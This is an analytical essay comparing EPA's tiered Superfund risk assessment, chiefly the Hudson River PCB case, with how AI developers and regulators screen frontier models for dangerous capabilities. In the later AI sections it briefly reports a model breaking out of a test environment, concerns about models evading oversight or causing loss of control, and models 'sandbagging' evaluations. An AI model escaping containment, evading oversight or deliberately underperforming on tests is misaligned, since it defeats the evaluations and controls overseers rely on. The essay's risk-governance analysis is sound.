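EPA could have stopped there, because even the average angler had a hazard index of 10, which was reason to act regardless of the cancer risk. The cancer estimates alone were less conclusive, since the central tendency estimate was below 1 in 10,000 and the RME estimate was above it.

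EPA went on to a probabilistic analysis because of the site's size and complexity and the high level of public interest. None of these reasons concerns how far the estimate was from the level of concern. General Electric also wanted a probabilistic analysis. It had called EPA's point-estimate approach overly conservative and argued for a microexposure simulation, which adds up short exposures, with a different fish consumption rate.

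### Seventy-two simulations

TAMS Consultants and Gradient Corporation prepared EPA's *Revised Human Health Risk Assessment* (2000) for the agency's New York regional office and the Army Corps of Engineers. For the simulation, the analysts replaced the single values for meals, years of fishing, body weight and cooking loss with distributions. They took most of their data on fishing habits from a 1991 survey of New York anglers.

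They considered a two-dimensional analysis but decided that they lacked the information to describe uncertainty about several important inputs, including the number of years people fish. Instead they ran a one-dimensional simulation 72 times with different combinations of input distributions. Each run had 10,000 simulated anglers, which makes 720,000 in all. The 1999 results for cancer, per 10,000, were:

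| Percentile of anglers | Low estimate | Base case | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 0.1 | 0.6 | 4 |
| 90th | 0.7 | 5 | 20 |
| 95th | 1 | 9 | 30 |
| 99th | 3 | 40 | 100 |

The reasonable maximum exposure (RME) point estimate of risk, 10 in 10,000, fell at about the 95th percentile of the base case. Risk at that percentile was 15 times the median, reflecting differences between anglers. Uncertainty about the inputs mattered more, because it gave the 95th percentile a 30-fold range, from 1 to 30 in 10,000.

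The low estimate put the 95th-percentile cancer risk at exactly 1 in 10,000, so a risk manager who believed it could have argued against a cleanup if cancer had been the only concern. But for other harms, the low estimate still gave a hazard index of 2 for the median angler and 11 for the 95th-percentile angler. Every version of the analysis supported action, so a more elaborate treatment of uncertainty would not have changed that decision either.

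Olsen and DeBofsky write that the simulation's close agreement with the point estimates "provided additional confidence" in the results that EPA used to support the remedy. EPA could also use the simulation to answer General Electric's complaint that the point estimate was too conservative. A panel of independent experts reviewed the work, and EPA's *Responsiveness Summary for Volume 2F*, which answers comments on the assessment, has a chapter on the Monte Carlo analysis.

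However, the two methods were not independent. EPA took the inputs for the point estimate from the same base case that it simulated, and both methods used the same forecasts of PCB levels in fish and the same toxicity values. If the 1991 survey understated how much fish people would eat without health warnings, for example, both results would be too low and would still agree. The simulation was good evidence that EPA had not combined too many cautious exposure inputs, but it did little to confirm that the inputs were right.

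The simulation also could not settle a dispute about toxicity. Kimbrough and colleagues had published a study of deaths among workers at two General Electric factories. EPA objected that more than 75% of the workers had never worked with PCBs and that most of the others had done so for only a few years. The agency expected to leave its cancer slope factors unchanged.

### An analysis that raised the estimate

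A smaller probabilistic analysis, of how long people fish in the upper river, did make a difference. Superfund assessors normally assume that exposure lasts as long as a person lives in an area. EPA's New York office worried that this would be too short for anglers, who may move and keep fishing in the same river, though others stop fishing without moving. The office combined the angler survey with census data on migration in the five counties around the upper river.

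The median and the 95th percentile were both higher than EPA's default values, and EPA based the 12 and 40 years in the point estimates on them. Going from the default of 30 years for an RME resident to 40 years would raise the lifetime dose by a third if PCB levels in the fish stayed constant. The actual increase was smaller because EPA forecast that the levels would decline.

Here the default was not cautious enough for the group at risk, contrary to the common expectation that probabilistic analysis will lower a cautious estimate. The one-third change was small compared with a tenfold exceedance, so it did not affect whether EPA should act.

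### Where EPA did not run a simulation

In the same assessment, EPA decided that a Monte Carlo analysis of fish consumption "was not warranted" for the Mid-Hudson, from the Troy dam to Poughkeepsie, because PCB levels there were lower than upstream.

That is a good reason only if the lower levels put the risk well below the level of concern. If PCB levels in the fish had been a tenth of those upstream, with everything else the same, the RME cancer risk would have been about 1 in 10,000, a level at which knowing the percentile might affect the decision. The hazard index would have been about 12, so the case for action would still have been strong. EPA's choice may have been right, but low concentrations alone don't justify it.

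### The cleanup goal, and the river since

In 2002 EPA chose to dredge the most contaminated sediment and let the rest of the river recover naturally. The goal was 0.05 mg of PCBs per kilogram of fish fillet, for an adult who eats 51 half-pound meals a year. The two interim targets are 0.2 mg/kg for someone who eats one meal a month and 0.4 mg/kg for someone who eats one every two months. PCB intake is almost the same in all three cases, between 0.54 and 0.58 mg a year.

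A cleanup goal based on the simulation could have been different. Because the hazard index is proportional to the PCB level in fish, that goal can be roughly calculated from the 1999 results. The hazard index was 116 in the RME point estimate and 82 at the base-case 95th percentile, so a goal that protected the angler at the 95th percentile would have been about 40% higher, or roughly 0.07 mg/kg. The low and high estimates for that percentile, 11 and 233, would have given goals of about 0.5 and 0.025 mg/kg. EPA kept the consumption rate from the point estimate. The simulation changed neither the decision to act nor the cleanup goal, but it showed how uncertain the goal was.

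Dredging from 2009 to 2015 removed 2.63 million cubic yards of sediment. According to *Extended Analysis of PCB Concentrations in Fish and Sediment* (2024), by the campaign group Riverkeeper, EPA had expected PCBs in fish across the upper river as a whole to fall to 0.4 mg/kg about five years after dredging (around 2020) and 0.2 mg/kg after about 16 years (around 2031). Riverkeeper argued that the risks were still far above EPA's acceptable range and, on current trends, would stay there for the foreseeable future. Friends of Clean Hudson's *Independent Review of Upper Hudson River Dredging Remedy* (2023) also concluded that the cleanup was not achieving its goals. EPA agrees that fish remain above 0.05 mg/kg, but its forecast implied that reaching that level would take longer than 16 years.

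The argument is now about how fast PCB levels in fish will fall. The 72 simulations could not have resolved it, because they examined differences in anglers' habits and took future PCB levels from EPA's river model. The wildlife refuge simulation had the same limitation.

The 2025 review is also an example of present practice. Olsen and DeBofsky checked the old inputs one at a time and reported no new simulation. They found that EPA's 2014 changes to default values, such as adult body weight, were too small to alter the conclusions, and they knew of no newer study of fish consumption that would alter them. They also compared the mix of dioxin-like PCBs in fish caught from 2018 to 2021 with the mix in the original assessment and found no substantial shift.

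For a risk this far above the level of concern, checking the inputs is probably enough. The review's greatest uncertainty is in the toxicity values. EPA planned to update the noncancer values for PCBs, but the work was still at its first step and had no current schedule.

### Portland Harbor: a smaller cleanup on paper

Portland Harbor in Oregon is another river site where PCBs in fish are the main reason for the cleanup. EPA chose its remedy in January 2017 after a baseline assessment that used point estimates. In *Application of probabilistic risk assessment*, Ruffle, Henderson and colleagues (2018) later simulated the anglers' risks before and after different cleanups. They fitted distributions to the baseline data and added more recent sediment and fish measurements.

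They found that a smaller cleanup, aimed at the areas with the most PCBs, could meet EPA's interim benchmarks as soon as the work ended for the "vast majority" of subsistence anglers who eat smallmouth bass fillets. Those benchmarks are a cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 and a hazard index of 10. The same cleanup would meet the long-term benchmarks, a cancer risk of 1 in 100,000 and a hazard index of 1, for most recreational anglers. They thought more sediment work would add almost nothing because background contamination would keep the fish from getting much cleaner.

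If EPA had accepted this analysis, the simulation would have supported a different remedy, but it came after EPA's decision. It also fits poorly with the 2001 guidance, which advises against using probabilistic methods to set cleanup goals when the baseline assessment contained only point estimates.

The finding supports a smaller cleanup less than it first appears to, because a remedy that meets the long-term benchmarks for "the majority" of recreational anglers could leave up to half of them above those levels, compared with one in ten at the bottom of the RME range. Subsistence anglers also eat more fish than recreational anglers do.

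The simulation's contribution to the result is also unclear. Ruffle and colleagues used newer data and mapped the most contaminated sediment, and either could have supported a smaller cleanup even with a point estimate. The argument about background contamination doesn't depend on a distribution of anglers, since PCBs from elsewhere would limit what any cleanup could achieve for any angler.

### Choosing the scenario at Rocky Flats and in Denver

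At Rocky Flats, a former nuclear weapons site in Colorado, much of the debate was about who might use the land. A consulting firm, RAC, studied the site independently with the support of a citizens' advisory board. RAC's *Rocky Flats Soil Action Level Project* describes seven scenarios for people who might be in the area. The firm also considered the effects of a fire after the cleanup and how long restrictions on the land would last. It arrived at a soil level of 10 picocuries of plutonium per gram, which was not the agencies' final cleanup level.

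The Department of Energy's *Sitewide Radiation Dose Assessment* later included, as one of several checks on uncertainty, a probabilistic calculation of the dose to a child living on one part of the site. Such a simulation can show how dose varies within a scenario, but someone still has to decide whether to plan for a child living there.

EPA faced a similar choice at a Denver site with arsenic and lead in residential soil. Its *Baseline Human Health Risk Assessment, Vasquez Boulevard and I-70 Superfund Site* (2001) came out in August, four months before the guidance. The cleanup removed soil with more than 70 parts per million of arsenic. The assessment gave a preliminary level of 47 parts per million for children who habitually eat soil, and EPA planned to address that risk through a voluntary health programme. The gap between 47 and 70 reflects a decision about how to protect these children,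 which EPA would still have had to make after a higher-tier analysis.

### Two cases outside Superfund

EPA's pesticide office has a clearer example of a simulation that changed a risk estimate. Until 1998, its software for short-term exposure assumed that farmers treated the entire crop, that every treated item carried the maximum legal residue, and that people ate a large amount of it, around the 95th percentile. Nobody knew where the result fell in the distribution of exposures.

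The office replaced this with a model that samples from data on people's diets and the residues in their food. For most of the pesticides it had reviewed by 2014, exposure at the 99.9th percentile was significantly lower than the old estimate. A pesticide could therefore fail under the old method and pass under the new one, even at such a protective percentile. EPA's white paper names no pesticide for which this happened, though it reports that the model supported legal limits for several.

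The contrast with the Hudson probably comes from differences in the point estimates. The old pesticide method combined worst-case assumptions about crops and residues with high consumption. On the Hudson, EPA used a local survey and set fish consumption at its 90th percentile, so the simulation had much less exaggeration to remove. This suggests that escalation is more likely to change an estimate when Tier 1 relies on bounding assumptions than when it uses good local data.

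In the second case, EPA ran a two-dimensional simulation of children's exposure to arsenic from treated wood in playsets and decks. The results were consistent with point estimates by other organisations. EPA then used the model to compare ways of reducing exposure. Sealing the wood reduced it most, and more frequent hand washing also helped. EPA recommended both measures to homeowners and, with the Consumer Product Safety Commission, spent two years testing how well different sealants worked.

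Here the simulation agreed with simpler methods about the risk, but it also helped EPA choose what to recommend. EPA called the model "pivotal" in its decisions on the wood preservative. A study that measured only whether a simulation moved the risk estimate across a threshold would miss this benefit.

### How far these cases go

The cases show that a simulation can confirm a point estimate, as on the Hudson, and can help compare remedies. None is a Superfund site where EPA followed the tiers after 2001 and then changed its decision because of a higher-tier analysis, so they cannot show how often that happens.

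EPA published the white paper partly to encourage probabilistic methods, so it had reason to choose successful examples. Marian Olsen, lead author for the case studies, worked in the office responsible for the Hudson and later co-wrote the 2025 review. Olsen's knowledge of the site makes both accounts valuable, but they are not independent evaluations. Outside analysts may have the opposite bias, since a simulation that supports a different cleanup from EPA's is more interesting to publish than one that agrees.

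Sites that stopped at Tier 1 have no simulation to compare with the point estimate. If the tiers wrongly passed some dangerous sites, a collection of probabilistic case studies would not include them.

Even a random sample of sites would have to be fairly large. If the extra analysis changed no decisions at three sites picked at random from those that went beyond Tier 1, the true share of changed decisions could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. With no changes at 30 such sites, the limit would be about 10%.

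EPA could collect this evidence from now on with little extra work. Before each simulation, the risk manager would write down what the site's decision and cleanup level would be without it, so that anyone reading the administrative record could see whether either one changed. To find mistakes at Tier 1, EPA would also need to take new measurements of the contamination at a random sample of sites that stopped there and run simulations with them.

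## How AI developers and regulators already screen and escalate

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, also start with simple tests and reserve more intensive ones for models that come close to a limit. But while escalation at a Superfund site means doing more analysis before choosing a cleanup, an AI developer often escalates safeguards instead, restricting what a model will do or who can use it, sometimes before it knows how dangerous the model is.

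### Thresholds for ability

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

Developers' frameworks differ in detail, but most work roughly like this:

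1. The developer gives a new model automated tests, such as questions about virology or hacking exercises.
2. If the model falls well short of the threshold, the developer goes ahead with its ordinary safeguards.
3. If the result is close, the developer turns to slower tests, in which experts try to misuse the model or volunteers attempt a task with its help.
4. Senior staff judge whether the model has crossed the threshold.
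5. If it has, or if they can't rule that out, the developer applies stricter safeguards.

The automated tests serve the same purpose as a Tier 1 point estimate, but they measure less. A Superfund estimate combines a chemical's potency with people's exposure to it, while a capability test measures only something like potency. It shows what a model could help a person do, but not how many people would try or how often they would succeed. The result is not a probability of harm, so nobody can compare it with a figure such as 1 in 10,000.

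As in Tier 1, a developer can guard against a false pass by assuming the worst. In December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though new models could pose a High risk, according to a short news item (Coulton, 2025). A developer that assumes this needs a test to justify removing High-level safeguards, but not to justify adopting them.

### Anthropic's two biology thresholds

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons, according to *CB Threat Models*, a set of online notes on the company's evaluations. CB-1 mainly concerns known weapons. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons, and a model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of the very specialised experts the team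 would otherwise need.

In an early case, Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reported tests that ranged from knowledge questions to trials of how much the model helped people trying to acquire a biological weapon. The tests did not show that the model was dangerous, but Anthropic could not rule out that it gave dangerous help, so the company released it under a stricter set of safeguards.

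In 2026 Anthropic judged that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, had probably crossed CB-1. It used classifiers (software that checks for dangerous exchanges as they happen), limited who could be exempt from them, rewarded people who found ways around them, and guarded the model against theft. With these safeguards in place, it called the remaining catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible", which a risk manager could not compare with a numerical level of concern.

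Anthropic then judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In Superfund terms, the estimate was close to the level of concern and confidence was low. EPA advises managers to keep investigating in that situation.

Before releasing the next version, Anthropic ran automated evaluations and evaluations that relied on people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, again put the model below CB-2, with some uncertainty. The company reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, agreed with that judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

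Tests that take little work seem to be running out at this level. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, noted that Anthropic depends on evaluations that take a lot of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test that MCNAIR knew of, which involved designing RNA sequences, dated from May 2026. *Section 2*, from the same online notes as the CB-1 definition, adds that Mythos Preview had already saturated many tests, scoring too close to the maximum for them to measure its ability. A saturated test can't clear a model, and if every new model fails the screen, the developer has to run the labor-intensive stage each time and tiering saves no work.

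According to the same notes, Anthropic's February 2026 policy puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. That makes sense when test results are no longer clear, but it leaves more to the company's judgement, which is harder for outsiders to check than a score against a threshold.

Anthropic also screens new models by comparing them with models it has already assessed. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reported that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk (the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions). This reasoning resembles a cautious point estimate, in that if the stronger model is acceptable, the weaker one should be too. It works less well for behaviour than for ability, because a weaker model can still behave worse. Anthropic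 therefore also looked for new problems in Opus 5's behaviour and found none that concerned it.

### Reviews at OpenAI

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In a separate incident, another of its models had broken out of a test environment. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

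OpenAI also tested Astra further. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had begun tightening its controls because of the preliminary evidence, and it used the later tests to decide what stronger safeguards Astra needed.

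OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages: research, staff use and public release. A model must pass a safety review, which also covers its safeguards, before moving to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it can't yet count on a model's good behaviour to prevent harm. Once staff use the model, it can reach the internet, internal messages and source code, so its behaviour matters more. Public release involves further tests, including some by outsiders for the most capable models.

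These reviews resemble Superfund's decision points, but exposure changes between their stages. Waiting prolongs residents' exposure at a waste site, whereas keeping a model isolated during review limits exposure. Much of the burden of waiting falls on the developer and on people who would have benefited from the model.

OpenAI wants the evidence for continuing a training run to develop into a safety case, a structured argument about the risk that is backed by evidence. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls them "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI will be hard. A safety case doesn't correspond to any Superfund tier, since it can contain a point estimate, a simulation or neither. It is closer to the administrative record, except that the developer has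 to assemble the argument before proceeding.

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the process. The roles resemble those of the risk assessor and risk manager, but everyone who fills them belongs to the organisation that wants to release the model. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from the inside. The pilot's protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

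### Escalating analysis and escalating safeguards

The cases so far combine the two kinds of escalation in different ways:

| Model | Open question | Further analysis | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Could it help people make known weapons? | Tests did not settle the question | Anthropic applied a stricter set |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Had it reached CB-2? | Automated and human-run evaluations | Anthropic kept its existing biology safeguards |
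| Astra | Had it reached Critical for cybersecurity? | Additional evaluations | OpenAI tightened controls before it had the answer, and required more afterwards |

Stricter safeguards can make further analysis unnecessary, as the stricter plutonium goal did at the former nuclear site. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because a dangerous request can look like ordinary research. People in other fields could use the model straight away, but biologists with harmless questions could not get answers. The more such a block hinders biologists, the more worthwhile it is to find out which questions are dangerous.

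Safeguards also change what the analyst has to study. Testing a model without them is the equivalent of Superfund's baseline risk assessment. Once a developer relies on a safeguard such as a classifier, the remaining risk is uncertain until the developer knows how often the classifier fails and whether a determined attacker can get round it.

### What the European code requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (July 2025) describes one way to comply. Its safety chapter lists four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

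For each risk, a signatory gathers evidence, tests the model, works out how the harm could happen, and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be a probability distribution, a word such as "moderate", or a cell in a grid of likelihood against impact, so the code doesn't require anything like a Tier 2 simulation.

The signatory then decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must define measurable risk tiers based at least partly on what the model can do, including at least one tier above the model's present level, and leave a safety margin. If the risk is not acceptable, or soon might not be, the signatory must take measures such as adding safeguards or restricting the model, then assess the risk again before going ahead.

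The code's tiers are levels of danger, so they correspond to Superfund's risk level of concern rather than to its tiers, which are levels of analysis. The signatories set the code's tiers themselves, whereas EPA's risk range is in a federal regulation. The code allows less analysis in one situation, when a model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process. Anthropic's comparison of Opus 5 with Fable 5 follows the same idea.

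Signing the code is voluntary, and a company that doesn't sign can show in other ways that it complies with the Act. The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Under the Act as adopted, the Commission could enforce them from August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission enforces the Act, not the code, but it can use the code as a detailed standard for judging a company.

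OpenAI (2026) describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as an explanation of how its practices align with the code and with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The framework covers OpenAI's released models and, in some cases, models the company uses internally, where the concern is that a model could evade oversight.

### Two attempts at quantitative modelling

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) borrows methods from nuclear power and aerospace. The assessor starts with a list of a system's features, such as its abilities, its knowledge of particular fields and the tools it can use. For each feature, the assessor traces the steps by which it could lead to harm in society, assigns the harm a likelihood band and a severity band, and records the evidence and assumptions. A software tool combines the results into a report card.

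Despite its name, this method is closer to a careful Tier 1 assessment than to a Monte Carlo analysis, because most of the numbers are bands that the assessor chooses by judgement. Its main strength is in looking for missing scenarios, the equivalent of fish left out of the assessment of a contaminated creek.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is closer to Tier 2. It contains nine models of cyberattacks, each of which breaks an attack into steps. The inputs are the number of attackers, how often they attack, the chance of success and the damage. Multiplied together, these give an expected loss:

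expected annual loss = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 groups each make ten attacks a year, 5% of attacks succeed and each success costs $200,000. The expected annual loss is $10 million. If AI raises the number of groups by 20%, the attacks per group by 50% and the chance of success from 5% to 8%, the expected loss almost triples to $28.8 million, even though no single input rises by more than 60%.

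Barrett and colleagues could not survey attackers the way EPA surveyed anglers, so they asked experts to estimate how each input would change if an AI model could solve tasks of a given difficulty on two cybersecurity tests, Cybench and BountyBench. They used a Delphi study, in which participants give estimates, see the group's answers and can revise their own. They also used language models in the role of experts to produce more estimates. A Monte Carlo simulation then combined the estimates and their uncertainty.

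In the results, AI increased the effectiveness, speed and reach of attacks, though how it did so varied between models. Barrett and colleagues acknowledged large uncertainty but argued that publishing numbers would at least let experts see exactly where they disagree.

Superfund uses the same technique in Tier 2, but these distributions describe uncertainty instead of variability, so they belong in the outer loop of a Tier 3 analysis. A 95th percentile from them expresses a level of confidence and doesn't identify a group of people who face a higher risk.

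Shared errors are especially dangerous when the data are opinions. Suppose each of the four inputs could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The combined estimate could be wrong by a factor of four either way if the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a log scale, but by a factor of 16 if the experts are too low or too high on everything at once. Simulated experts may make this worse because language models learn from much of the same text, and adding more of them would make the average steadier but not more accurate.

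### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

An experiment can replace some of this guesswork. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to work with AI models or with only the internet. From June to August 2025, the participants attempted real laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps for producing a virus from genetic material.

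The AI group did no better on the main measure. About 5.2% of its members (roughly four people) completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group (roughly five). On one task, growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

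So few people completed the core tasks that the trial can't rule out a large effect. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of the completion rate with AI to the rate without it, so AI could have cut the rate by four-fifths or nearly tripled it. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% would have required about 630 participants, four times as many as the trial had.

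In Superfund terms, the trial provides new data, like a survey of how long biologists stay in their jobs, and is not a higher-tier calculation. An assessor could use the data in a risk model at any tier. The trial is also much better evidence than a multiple-choice test, because it measures whether people can do the work rather than whether an AI model can describe it.

But the data aged quickly. The paper came out in February 2026, about six months after the laboratory work ended. When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.2 in November, that work was about 15 months old, and the company had already judged that an earlier model probably crossed the threshold for helping people who have basic training. Although an old measurement of PCBs in river sediment can still be informative, a trial of mid-2025 models sets no upper limit on what later models can do.

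### Amodei's proposal for mandatory checks and a wait

All of this depends heavily on companies' choices. In November 2026 Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed making more of it compulsory. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants US legislation built on five principles, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out in detail:

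- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models. The government could block a release or an internal training run that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with "roughly employee-like access".
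- A speed limit would stop AI from improving itself without human involvement. One form would be a waiting period before a much more capable model could help build its successors.
- The law would also moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The waiting period would be 60 to 90 days (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work (Parekh, 2026, in the newsletter article *AI*). The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Its CEO, Amodei, called this delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). By that measure, a legally required wait of up to twice as long would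 heavily burden a company that had to observe it alone, which is one reason to apply it to every company.

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". Sacks argued that the costs are fixed, so large developers can absorb them but businesses that make many small custom models cannot. This objection is weaker if, as Parekh reports, the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. But exempting smaller models is also risky because people can download some of them and remove their safeguards.

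Another complaint is that Amodei has a stake in the outcome. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) asked whether the AI industry should police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Amodei's November plan partly answers this by giving regulators the power to test and block models, and he agrees that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution. A leading company could still gain from rules that slow its rivals, so the plan's details deserve the same scrutiny as a risk assessment written by a responsible party.

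Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed legislation but considers even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate". He doubts Amodei's premise that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small. If he is right, a company could pass every assessment in the plan and still build something too dangerous.

Others worry that any slowdown would help China catch up. In response, Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with tighter export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, and with better protection for American developers' models.

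A waiting period gives evaluators time to work, but it is not itself an analysis or a safeguard against misuse. It may also be too short. The laboratory phase of the novice trial ran from June to August, so a similar trial would take up most or all of a 60- to 90-day wait before anyone had analysed the results. Automated tests might need only a few days. Unlike a Superfund assessment, a fixed wait ends on a set date whether or not the evaluators have an answer.

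## Whether tiers suit policy on AI catastrophe risk

A fixed waiting period settles something that Superfund's tiers leave open: how long a decision can wait for analysis. EPA can usually leave it open because a waste site changes slowly. Slow change is one of seven conditions that make tiers work there. EPA has no such list, but its method depends on all of them:

- The first estimate reliably errs high, so a site that passes is probably safe.
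- Everyone compares the estimate with the same level of concern.
- New data can narrow the range of possible answers.
- Specialists accept the form of the risk equation.
- There is time for another round of analysis.
- One accountable risk manager decides when to stop.
- Mistakes stay local, and EPA can usually correct them later.

Some waste sites fail one of these conditions. For example, the first estimate may be too low if the assessor doesn't know that residents eat fish from a contaminated creek. AI fails more of the conditions, and how badly depends on the kind of risk. The comparison to a waste site fits specific misuse, such as a novice using a model to make a known virus, better than it fits loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's intentions and people cannot stop them.

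### Does a first estimate err high?

The best evidence that benchmark tests err on the side of caution is that they overstate how well models do real work. Researchers often describe a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A developer can add more caution by testing a model without safeguards and assuming that attackers use it skilfully.

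*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, argues that many current methods may give only a lower bound on total risk, because any risk model covers only some of the ways AI could cause harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI models may also "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on tests.

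Replacing saturated tests is also expensive. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than $1 million. A first screen that expensive removes much of the reason for having tiers.

Forecasts of ability are also hard to keep cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisited a January forecast that the longest time horizon at 50% success would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks a new model had reached about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66, and Cotra judged the forecast much too low. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues 2026), an update from the evaluation nonprofit METR, put public models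 at up to 27 hours, which is close to Cotra's original figure but was measured on a new and harder set of tasks.

Naam and the workshop experts can both be right. Naam's evidence is about how skilled a model is, while the experts worry that an estimate will miss some routes to harm. An estimate could overstate a model's skill 33-fold and still omit a route that nobody had thought of. A cautious first screen therefore seems feasible for one named kind of misuse. It is much less believable for AI risk as a whole, or for loss of control, where the list of routes is least complete.

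### A level of concern for catastrophes

Superfund has a risk threshold of 1 in 10,000, though people disagree about how to apply it. The European code lets companies set their own thresholds. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, as Jackson and colleagues describe it, covers risks that could plausibly contribute to an event with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. It specifies the size of the harm but not an acceptable probability. Amodei writes that the right choices can make AI's risks "very small", which could mean one in a thousand or one in a billion.

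Touzet and colleagues think society should decide the limit, and they describe a workable arrangement in which regulators set the tolerable risk in advance and compare developers' results with it. Supporters of "red lines" object to the idea of a tolerable risk. They point to the chemical and biological weapons treaties, which ban the weapons instead of reducing their risk to an agreed level.

Superfund's acceptable range for individual cancer risk would not work for AI catastrophes. Suppose an AI-assisted attack would kill 10 million of the world's 8 billion people and has a 0.001 chance of happening each year. Each person's risk of dying in one is 1.25 in 1,000,000 a year, or about 0.9 in 10,000 over 70 years, which is just inside that range. Yet the expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, and the chance of at least one such attack in 70 years is about 7%. A limit on individual risk suits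 cancers that strike people separately, but a catastrophe needs a limit on the risk of the event itself, and nobody has agreed on one.

### Data and the form of the model

Taking more soil samples usually reduces uncertainty about the average. Touzet and colleagues are fairly hopeful that AI risk analysts can do something similar by combining expert judgement with trials and incident records, then updating as evidence arrives. Jackson and colleagues suggest using randomised trials to check one step of a risk model even when nobody can check the whole model.

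They are less hopeful about the whole. Analysts can test a flood model against flood records, but the AI catastrophes they want to model have not happened, and waiting for them would defeat the purpose. Measuring how much AI adds to attacks is also getting harder, because as attackers adopt AI, records of attacks without it will become scarce and analysts will lose their baseline.

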